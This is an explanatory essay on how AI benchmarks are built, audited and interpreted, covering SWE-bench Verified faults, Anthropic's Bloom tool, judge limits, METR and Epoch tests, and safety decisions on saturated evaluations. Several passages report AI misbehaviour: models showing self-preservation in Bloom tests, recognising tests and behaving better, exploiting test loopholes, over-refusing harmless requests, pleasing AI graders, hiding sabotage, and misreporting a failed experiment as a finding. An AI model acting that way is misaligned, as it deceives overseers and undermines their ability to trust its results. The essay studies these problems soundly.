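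### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The faults in SWE-bench Verified took far more labour to find. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

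In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details of one particular solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description did not mention. One task came from a code change that had fixed three faults in a mathematics library, but the task description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault and failed because of the other two.

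Three engineers had reviewed each of these tasks in 2024, when OpenAI built the benchmark to remove such problems. That review took about 5,100 readings (1,699 × 3), while the audit took at least 828 (138 × 6). The later reviewers had a large advantage because they could focus on tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed. This kind of search should become more efficient as models improve, because a growing share of the tasks they fail will be faulty. But it cannot find graders that accept bad work, since models pass those tasks.

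OpenAI used AI much more heavily to look for contamination. GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Another model judged how much of the task their answers revealed. All three had memorised parts of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task and its solution when given only the task's ID. Testing three models on 500 tasks took 1,500 conversations, which would have been very tedious for people. OpenAI's staff only had to review the worst cases.

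A test with short numerical answers can't reject a correct solution because of a function's name. A simpler grader would therefore have avoided many of the tests' faults, but it might have had others. A program can check the answers in FrontierMath, but many of its original problems contained errors, and finding those takes a mathematician. Contamination can affect any public test, however simple.

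OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro, then found that roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken too, The Decoder reported. Both benchmarks take their tasks from existing software projects and grade answers with hidden tests, so a quick replacement can have the same faults as the original. For new benchmarks, OpenAI favours having experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, which it admits is "resource-intensive".

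Some evaluators still maintain the old benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed", but the organisation still runs the 484 tasks that work on its systems, and it substantially upgraded its scaffold in the month OpenAI gave up the benchmark.

### Building a behaviour test with Bloom

Anthropic's Bloom, which tests how models tend to behave rather than what they can do, automates more of the work than any of these efforts. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) used it to build tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models. One behaviour was delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs.

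A researcher starts by writing a description of the behaviour and choosing settings, such as the length of the conversations. The researcher can also supply examples, and for delusional sycophancy the team supplied two. Bloom then works in four stages:

- **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it might appear and why it matters.
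- **Ideation.** A model invents situations that might bring out the behaviour, such as a user who believes in a telepathic link with a pet. It specifies the user's character and the instructions that the tested model will receive.
- **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and any software tools involved, and talks to the tested model. It adapts to the replies, so no two conversations need be the same.
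- **Judgment.** A model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Another model summarises the results of the whole suite.

The team devised, refined and generated the four tests in "only a few days", whereas BBQ took half a year. For each behaviour and tested model, the team generated three suites of 100 conversations, or 19,200 in all. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

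The researcher still has to read sample conversations and adjust the settings until they capture the intended behaviour, which Gupta and colleagues describe as the most hands-on part. Someone also has to name the behaviour in advance. Anthropic's companion tool, Petri, explores a model's behaviour more freely and may turn up problems nobody expected. Researchers can then use Bloom to measure how common those problems are.

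### How far to trust the results

To check that Bloom detects real differences, the team instructed models to adopt ten odd habits, such as flattering users or defending the moral worth of objects, and compared them with the same models without those instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the habits. For the tenth, self-promotion, the team read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

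The team also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared the scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5 reached only 0.47, but the team had refined the judging instructions by studying Claude's mistakes, which probably gave the Claude models an advantage.

With only 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Each of the 12 behaviours had only three or four conversations, too few to show whether the judge is reliable on that behaviour. A judge can also have a high correlation and still be consistently too strict or too lenient, which would change how many conversations reach a score of 7. The team therefore checked whether people and Opus 4.1 put conversations in the same broad score range, and found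 that the two agreed most at the lowest and highest scores.

Opus 4.1 ran every stage of the published tests, including those on Anthropic's own models, which had the lowest rates overall. Favouritism could explain this, although the same judge gave some Claude models very poor results, with Anthropic reporting self-preservation in 85% of conversations with Opus 4.1 itself and 82% with Claude Sonnet 4. A more worrying explanation for some of the low rates is that the newest Claude models often recognised that they were being tested. Grok 4 often did too, yet it showed each of the four behaviours in at least 43% of conversations, so recognising a test does not guarantee a good result.

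Changing the model that conducts the conversations can change the results considerably. One of the odd habits was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The altered and ordinary models differed on this habit by about 6 points on the ten-point scale when other models played the user, but by only about 1 point when GPT-5 did. Researchers who regenerate a suite with a newer model may therefore get different scores even if the tested model has not changed. They can link the results by running both versions of the suite on the same models, as they would after replacing any other test, but only while the model that conducted the old conversations remains available.

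Rankings are usually more stable than scores. In a test of whether four Claude models favoured themselves, the order was fairly stable when the team changed the number of examples (agreement of 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings) or the length of the conversations (0.63). It changed much more when the team altered how long the testing model reasoned (0.38). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every version, while the ranks of the other three varied.

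Bloom is also a poor substitute for the tests that are hardest to rebuild. Gupta and colleagues advise against using it to check whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, because the judge may not be able to tell. Its software tools are simulated, so the tested model's actions have no real consequences. A team could use Bloom to add tests for ten behaviours to a suite in a few weeks, but would still need another way to build a three-week programming project.

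### The limit on model judges

How much labour an AI judge saves depends on how many human grades evaluators still need to correct its mistakes. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at most halve the number of human grades needed for a given precision.

Suppose evaluators have unlimited free grades from the judge and a smaller number from people. The judge's average may be too high or too low, so they use the human grades to measure its error and correct for it. With the best correction, the share of human grades they still need is

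share needed = 1 − *ρ*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the correct ones. A judge that grades at random saves no human work, and a perfect judge, with a *ρ* of 1, removes the need for it.

On a yes-or-no question, a judge that relies on its own answer grades correctly only when that answer is right. If it is as accurate as the tested model, it makes as many grading mistakes as the model makes errors. For example, if both are right 90% of the time, the most helpful judge of this kind would reject all ten wrong answers in every hundred, but also ten right ones, so half of its rejections would be mistakes. More generally, if the model's accuracy *p* is at least 50%, evaluators using such a judge still need at least 1/(2*p*) of the human grades they would need without it.

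| Accuracy of model and judge | Human grades needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 833 |
| 75% | 667 |
| 90% | 556 |
| 100% (the limit) | 500 |

The savings are therefore smallest on difficult tests, where accuracy is low. This is a serious problem for evaluators of a new leading model, because they may have no better model to use as a judge. Without fresh human grades, the Center for AI Safety's judge of freelance work was far too lenient with the newest models.

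Evaluators can get round the limit by giving the judge information that the tested model lacks, such as an answer key or the results of running the code. In Bloom's sabotage test, the judge knew the harmful goal that the tested model was trying to hide, so it needed less skill to spot the sabotage. Some behaviours are also easier to recognise than to avoid. For example, a model may detect flattery in a conversation even if it often flatters users itself.

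Bloom's results fit this. If a correlation of 0.86 held for the average score, evaluators would need only about 26% of the human grades, and at 0.75 they would need about 44%. Both savings exceed the limit for a judge with no advantage over the tested model. These estimates are rough because Gupta's team measured agreement between rankings, and the formula requires the correlation between scores.

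### METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations

With Bloom, people still decide what to measure and whether the samples measure it. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR tried giving models more of this work. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

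The newest models did better than that suggests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". A design could presumably count as competent work and still not be worth running, for instance because it measures something METR can already measure. Faisal finds the rating promising but notes that METR included few tasks of this kind, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

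METR's staff also have unusually high standards, because they design evaluations for a living and need tests that reveal something new about the best models. A company that wants 30 tests of whether its assistant handles refunds correctly needs much less originality, and current models can probably write most of those tests.

The trial matters more for some failures than for others. If a test fails because its answers have leaked, evaluators need new tasks of the same kind and can follow the existing design. When models saturate a test, more tasks of the same kind won't help. The ARC Prize Foundation had to move from coloured grids to games, and METR needed much longer tasks. Models still seem weakest at choosing a new direction like this, so AI may shorten repairs after contamination well before it shortens the search for a successor to a saturated test.

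### What would show that the trade-off had changed

To find out how fast people and AI systems can build complex tests, researchers would need to measure the time it takes to produce one that works. Reports of tests built in days are not enough, because a faulty test can also be finished quickly.

One experiment would have two teams replace the same failed benchmark, such as a set of programming tasks. Both could use as much AI as they liked, but one would have 40 hours of expert labour and the other 400. Comparing amounts of human time would avoid METR's difficulty in finding developers willing to work without AI. Engineers who did not know which team had written which tasks would then review about 120 randomly chosen tasks from each. This would give them roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fault rates of 5% and 16%. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of the tasks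 in SWE-bench Verified are faulty.

The reviewers would have to look for graders that accept bad work or reject good work. They could run an agent that does nothing, ask experts whether they would use solutions that had passed, and try to cheat. The researchers would also keep both benchmarks running for six months and record the hours spent on repairs, since a test that is quick to build may need constant fixing.

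A separate trial could measure whether AI can take over the reviewing. Researchers would plant faults in some sound tasks, such as a hidden test that requires a function name the task description never mentions. They would then count how many of the faults an AI reviewer found and how many of the remaining sound tasks it wrongly rejected. They should write new tasks for this, because recent models may have read about the faults in SWE-bench Verified.

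If the 40-hour benchmark proved as sound as the 400-hour one and needed no more upkeep, rebuild time would no longer be a strong reason to prefer simple tests of programming, though cost might still be. In the earlier example, the large suite's build cost would have to fall from $300,000 to $54,000 for that suite to match the small one's original cost of $6,000 a month, and automation would make the small suite cheaper too.

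Tests that depend on human working times would remain slow to replace whatever the result.

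## What a reader can learn from one score or many

Results from simple suites seem easier to interpret. Anyone can see that 80% is higher than 60%, and Wei could not think of a great test without a single-number result. But a single score may look clear only because it leaves out complicating details. A broad suite shows more of those details but also gives readers many more numbers to misinterpret.

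### A bias score of zero

Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 on the stereotyping test BBQ because they were not answering the questions. The team at first hoped it had reduced bias. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at the company, asked whether anyone had run a simple control to check that the models were answering at all. Anthropic described the results as "technically unbiased" but "completely useless".

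A model can score 0 on a bias benchmark by answering every question correctly, by giving stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers equally often, or by giving no usable answers, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. The share of questions answered would have identified the models that gave no usable answers, and calculating it takes almost no work because the evaluator already has the responses. But the evaluator has to think of calculating it, and most users of a benchmark don't work with the person who built it, who might suggest the check.

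Companies more often report BBQ's accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy would probably have exposed the silent models, but it doesn't distinguish prejudice from bad reasoning. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

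*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how different benchmarks rank the same models. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A company could therefore improve its published record on bias by making its model better at reasoning.

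### Whether a test measures what its name claims

Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for. The idea comes from psychology, where testers cannot directly observe traits such as personality.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced new benchmarks for language models. The search began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model cut these to 522, from which 29 experts selected the final 445. For each paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was said to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the evidence given for the paper's claims.

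About a fifth of the papers did not define what they measured. Of those that did, 47.8% used a contested definition, as tests of "harmlessness" often do. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53.4% gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including many of the benchmarks in this debate.

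Bean and colleagues recommend that builders define the concept they are testing, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose tasks that represent the whole concept, explain any reuse of old data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse models' errors, and justify the test's relevance. Analysing errors would have caught the silent models at Anthropic.

Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose builders called it useful for probing reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest letting models answer with a formula that the grader calculates, so that an arithmetic mistake doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but think the claim that it tests "logical reasoning" needs more support.

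This advice favours small suites in one way, because a team can examine one benchmark more thoroughly than fifty. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-sampled set of tasks can be more valid than a large one. But some faults show up only when researchers compare many benchmarks. Desai's team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to find out whether tests with the same label agree and differ from tests with other labels.

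Knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as with other knowledge tests. Among safety tests, however, two tests of bias, or two of whether a model refuses harmful requests, might rank models in unrelated or even reversed orders. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. A table with columns for knowledge, reasoning and bias may therefore contain fewer separate results than it appears, and some columns may be mislabeled.

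DecodingTrust-Fair asks a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, gender, age and education, then penalises differences in its predictions between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore do worse, and scores correlated more closely with knowledge tests than with bias tests.

Weak agreement does not prove that a safety test is faulty, because bias may consist of several unrelated problems. Desai's team didn't remove the general factor that makes most scores rise together, which could explain why the capability tests are hard to tell apart. The study covered only single-exchange, automatically scored tests, so it provides little evidence about agents.

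It did find one pair of labels that were clearly worth reporting separately. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, just as a model that answers nothing can get a perfect bias score. Adding a second test that such a model would fail is probably the easiest useful way to broaden a suite.

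### Fifty results and at least one false alarm

Suppose a developer compares a new version of a model with the old one on 50 tests, and investigates any change so large that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. If nothing has really changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

On average there will be 2.5 of them, assuming that the errors in different tests are independent. This is reasonable when the tests share no tasks, even if good models tend to do well on all of the tests.

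The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.1% for each test. The chance of at least one false alarm falls back to about 5%. But a real change that the original rule would have caught 80% of the time is now caught only 31% of the time. Getting back to 80% would take about 2.2 times as many tasks in every test.

A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. Evaluators can also leave the first round uncorrected and repeat only the flagged tests with new tasks. The table compares these options when ten of the 50 scores have really changed, each by an amount the uncorrected rule would detect 80% of the time.

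| Rule | Real changes found (out of 10) | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | about 3 | 0.04 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 5 | 0.2 |
| No correction, then repeat flagged tests | about 6 | 0.1 |

Repeating the flagged tests increases the amount of testing by about 20% and requires unused tasks. A product team that can investigate a false alarm in an hour may prefer no correction.

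A single average of the 50 scores avoids the problem, because there is only one result to check. It is also better at detecting a small change that affects every score. If every score rose by half its standard error, few would stand out, but the average would rise by about 3.5 of its own standard errors. The average is much worse at detecting an isolated fault. If one score fell by four standard errors and the other 49 stayed the same, the average would fall by less than 0.6 of its standard error, which is too little to notice.

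### Choosing what to publish

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if readers know how many tests the developer ran. If two models are equally good and their developers run both on 50 tests, each developer has about a 72% chance of finding at least one test on which its model has a statistically significant lead. Both could publish an honest result and claim to be ahead.

Limiting everyone to one benchmark would reduce this freedom, but developers could still choose how to run it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Someone who saw only GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with the adapter would assume that OpenAI's model was ahead.

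Developers can also choose what to measure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported both accuracy and speed on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use. The model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model was better on both measures, but if it had been faster and less accurate, OpenAI could have emphasized its speed.

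A developer could make its choices easier to trust by listing its tests, settings and main measure before seeing any results, then publishing all the results. An outside evaluator that runs the same tests on every model has less reason to favour one result, although it still decides which tests to include.

### What the time-horizon chart does not mean

Readers can misunderstand a single number even when its publisher explains it at length. METR answers common questions about its time-horizon chart on the same page, and many of the answers begin with "No".

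An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any intellectual work that takes a person eight hours, because METR's suite covers so few subjects. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed greatly in length, and those for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter.

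An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can automate every job. The human times behind it come from people new to the project, and most jobs involve working with colleagues and pursuing goals that a program can't score. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

The 50% success rate also causes confusion. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes. The same curve puts 99% reliability at tasks of about 20 seconds, but that figure is mostly an extrapolation. An evaluator would need around 300 varied tasks of each length to have a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred failure, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the estimate. Someone deciding whether to hand over a day's work needs the success rate on that sort of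 work, which the chart's main number doesn't give.

The chart is also incomplete as a ranking. In May 2026 it had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, because METR has limited staff and publishes only estimates it is confident in.

METR's chart fits in a social media post, but its warnings would fill several pages. A broader suite might not solve this problem, since people could share one of its charts just as easily. METR has helped by publishing its raw data and analysis code, which outsiders used to show that the treatment of failed human attempts changes the horizons a lot but has little effect on their growth rate.

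### Six models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tried to test more directly whether models can do useful work by giving them its own staff's tasks. The idea comes from its *How close is AI to taking my job*, which proposed choosing tasks that people do at work and regularly checking how well AI does them. Researcher Anson Ho tried this in February, and AI failed every task.

By October, Epoch AI had turned the exercise into a benchmark with five categories of work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that staff marked each piece of work against the requirements they would set for a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The best two of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and a human employee would have had to revise or redo their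 work on every task.

In Hong's November test, none of the six models met the standard for an employee. The six included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index had ranked the models acceptably, since the two leaders on Epoch AI's own tasks in October were also at the top of the index. But no point on its scale means "good enough work", so a reader needed the local test to tell whether the best model met that standard.

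It also revealed mistakes that a benchmark score would have hidden. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anthropic's researchers had made a similar mistake with BBQ three years earlier, when they treated unanswered questions as a lack of bias. Fable 5.1 had seen many examples when it was asked for a graphic in the house style, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

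The 65% does not mean that models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues note, they may be meeting the easier requirements. Also, if a task had ten requirements and a model met each of them 65% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 90%, it would meet all ten about 35% of the time. The number of acceptable tasks could therefore stay near zero for a long while as partial scores rise, and then climb quickly.

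The finding that no model met the standard also needs care. Epoch AI had removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If it removes every task that models learn to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones they can't do. Readers would learn more if Epoch AI kept a list of the tasks it had retired and when.

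A test of one organisation's work is a poor guide to work elsewhere. Epoch AI's staff write research and make charts to their own taste, and another employer might accept output that they would reject. The Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark of freelance projects, covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video and audio. In July, Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. This result is a better guide to freelance work in general, but a law firm or a hospital would learn more from copying Epoch AI's method than from either organisation's results.

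### An index, a profile or the full record

What readers learn about GPT-6 Astra depends on how its results are reported. On the capability index, it led with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. Jaeho Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that the model had set a record of 170 in maths but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. By reading the model's work, Epoch AI's staff found that it could mistake its own faulty setup for a discovery, which neither the overall score nor the subject scores would have revealed.

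An index suits journalists, officials and others who follow AI progress from a distance and want to know roughly how fast models are improving. They also need an uncertainty range, because without one they may treat a two-point lead as decisive. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI changed the statistical model behind its index in November, partly to provide better-justified ranges and direct comparisons between models.

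An index is less useful to someone choosing a model for daily work. GPT-6.2 Astra is near the top, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most user feedback on it was negative because it struggles to work out what the user wants, although it solves very hard problems. Mowshowitz also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If so, it would do better on AI-graded tests than its users' experience suggests.

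Buyers with a particular job in mind are better off with a profile, which gives a separate score for each kind of work. On Lee's figures, a software company would have preferred Fable 5.1 to GPT-6 Astra, despite the index. Developers also need a profile to see what a new version does worse than the last one. Whoever publishes a profile should say how many scores they checked and which tests share a format, so that readers don't mistake one weakness with AI graders for five separate ones.

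Transcripts, the full records of what a model did, are most useful to other evaluators and to people who maintain benchmarks. They can show whether a model cheated, misunderstood the task or ran into broken software. Few other readers have time to read them, since 1,000 attempts at ten minutes each would take one person about four working weeks. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to help find suspicious attempts, which reduces the amount people have to read.

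A publisher can also mislead people by choosing the most impressive or embarrassing transcripts. A random sample avoids this and doesn't have to be large. A sample of sixty attempts has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 5% of all attempts. A handful would have been enough to reveal the problem with the silent models at Anthropic.

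## When a safety decision rests on the results

Releasing a dangerous model because nobody tested for the danger may cause harm that the developer cannot undo, whereas ranking two models in the wrong order may lose it some customers. This difference favours broad suites, but a broad suite is no help if its maintainers are still repairing it when the model is due for release.

The two invented suites from earlier give a rough idea of the trade-off between coverage and downtime. The large one covered ten abilities but was out of use 40% of the time, while the small one covered one ability and was out of use 11% of the time. Suppose each ability is dangerous and a working test always detects it. If a new model has one of the ten abilities, each equally likely, the large suite detects it 60% of the time and the small one about 9% of the time. The small suite does better only if the ability it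 tests accounts for more than about two-thirds of the total risk (0.60 / 0.89 ≈ 0.67).

This calculation assumes that suites fail at random times, which makes both designs look better than they are. Usually a new model saturates the test, so the gap begins just when someone has to make a safety decision about that model.

### How an easy test can exclude a danger

Most of Anthropic's tests for catastrophic risks are rule-out evaluations, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model. To build a rule-out evaluation, designers look for an easier-to-test skill that the dangerous ability requires. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. A model that can't complete software tasks lasting two to eight hours couldn't do that job, so a small, automatically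 graded set of such tasks can be enough to rule out that ability.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing it. A model may complete every eight-hour task and still be unable to manage a week of ambiguous work, so a pass means only that the test can no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic also uses rule-in evaluations, which are harder to pass and are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. Even then, the chief executive and another senior officer make the decision after considering all the evidence.

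Safety decisions become harder when a model has passed the easy tests and nobody has a harder one that it fails. Opus 4.6 had reached that point in three fields by February 2026.

| Field | Automated tests | What Anthropic relied on instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Most saturated | A survey of 16 employees |
| Biology | Largely saturated | Trials with experts, and experts probing the model |
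| Cybersecurity | All saturated | No formal threshold to judge; the company planned harder tests and more monitoring |

In one of the AI research tests, whether the model passed depended on the scaffold. The model had to make machine-learning code run faster, and Anthropic had set the threshold at a 300-fold speed-up, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. Its standard result was therefore below about 214-fold, so an evaluator who had used only the standard scaffold would have recorded a fail.

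For its decision on AI research, Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. None thought this was more likely than not. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so either their experiences or their ways of estimating differed widely. Anthropic argued that measuring the model's real effects on the company's research could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks.

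METR (2026) disagreed in May, after reviewing the risk report that Anthropic had based largely on this survey. It found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's poor record at answering such questions accurately. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on the model's time horizon and early MirrorCode results, but the time-horizon estimate was very uncertain.

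The biology trials came closer to measuring the danger than an automated test could. In one, 20 biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours on a creative research problem, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly consider any plan likely to succeed. In another trial, experts wrote a difficult laboratory protocol, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. The average was 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The groups testing Opus 4.6 had three days and the earlier ones had four, so the higher error count may not mean the newer model is less helpful.

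Anthropic had also changed the warning threshold for that trial. It had previously treated an average below 4.5 errors as a warning sign, but lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. The result for Opus 4.6 was the same under both thresholds. A future model whose users averaged three errors would trigger a warning under the old threshold but not the new one. The experts may well have been right, but changing the threshold between models makes it harder to tell whether the danger is growing.

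In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but thought the formal tests no longer revealed much and the system for making release decisions had broken down. Mowshowitz also thought other developers' systems were worse.

Anthropic responded to the uncertainty partly by preparing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, though its policy required such a report only for models that had crossed the AI research threshold. When a precaution isn't too burdensome, a developer can adopt it early and doesn't need a test that can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

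Outside checks took longer than the release schedule allowed. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report on 12 March, more than a month after the model came out, and its review of the AI research section in May.

### What replaced the saturated tests

Anthropic took a simpler approach in its *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, concluding that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable existing model. This comparison needs little more than a ranking, so a fairly small suite can support it. But any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one dangerous field.

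When a model advances the frontier, its developer can't support a safety decision by comparing it with a stronger model. For such models, Anthropic has begun to estimate how much AI speeds up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from a later card. These figures concern the danger itself rather than a skill it requires, but outsiders can't reproduce them by downloading a set of tasks.

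### What a clean result can prove

Even a test that a model never fails leaves some risk. The earlier rule, that finding a failure with rate *p* takes about 3/*p* runs, also works in reverse. The chance that *n* independent runs show no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
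|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to Anthropic's survey too. If the 16 employees had been a random sample of a large staff, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have held the opposite view.

A low failure rate can still be unsafe. At 0.1%, a model that receives a million requests a day of the kind tested could fail 1,000 times a day. Low rates also matter when a user can try again, and AISI writes that "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test". If a model completes a harmful task 1% of the time, someone who can recognise success has about a 95% chance of getting it within 300 attempts.

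With a fixed number of runs, testing for more dangers loosens the bound on each. An evaluator with 3,000 runs can test for one danger and bound it at 0.1%, or test for 30 dangers and bound each at only 3%. The first choice leaves 29 dangers unexamined, and the second could miss a failure that thousands of users would meet. A sensible evaluator would probably use most of the runs on dangers where a rare failure would do great harm, and a few on each of the others. Testing for more dangers also produces more false alarms, as described earlier, but a false alarm usually takes only a few days to check.

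The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Three thousand conversations in English are weak evidence of how a model will handle requests in another language or behave when it works unsupervised for a week. Running the same ten tasks 3,000 times also doesn't test 3,000 independent situations.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use breaks the link between the two. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other runs give any information about its behaviour in real use, so the bound becomes

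*p* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*)

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, only 300 are informative, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Evaluators also don't know *r*, the share of tests the model recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. More tests of the same artificial kind therefore add less assurance than their number suggests.

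Anthropic tried to measure how recognising a test affects Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results changed little. Its ordinary scores on those behaviours were therefore probably a little too favourable, though the suppression may have affected the model in other ways.

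One remedy is to examine how the model behaves during real work, when there are fewer signs that it is being tested. Anthropic also did this with Opus 4.6, using data from employees and from outside users who had agreed to share it. But trial users may never create the rare situation that matters, and they can't replace testers who try to make the model do harm.

A model can also influence a test if it helps to run the test or analyse the results. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. The company saw no sign that the model had interfered and did not think the risk significant, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand. A large suite with complicated software leaves more for a model to repair and is harder for people to check in full.

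The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that testing before release had become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release.

### The UK's cyber ranges

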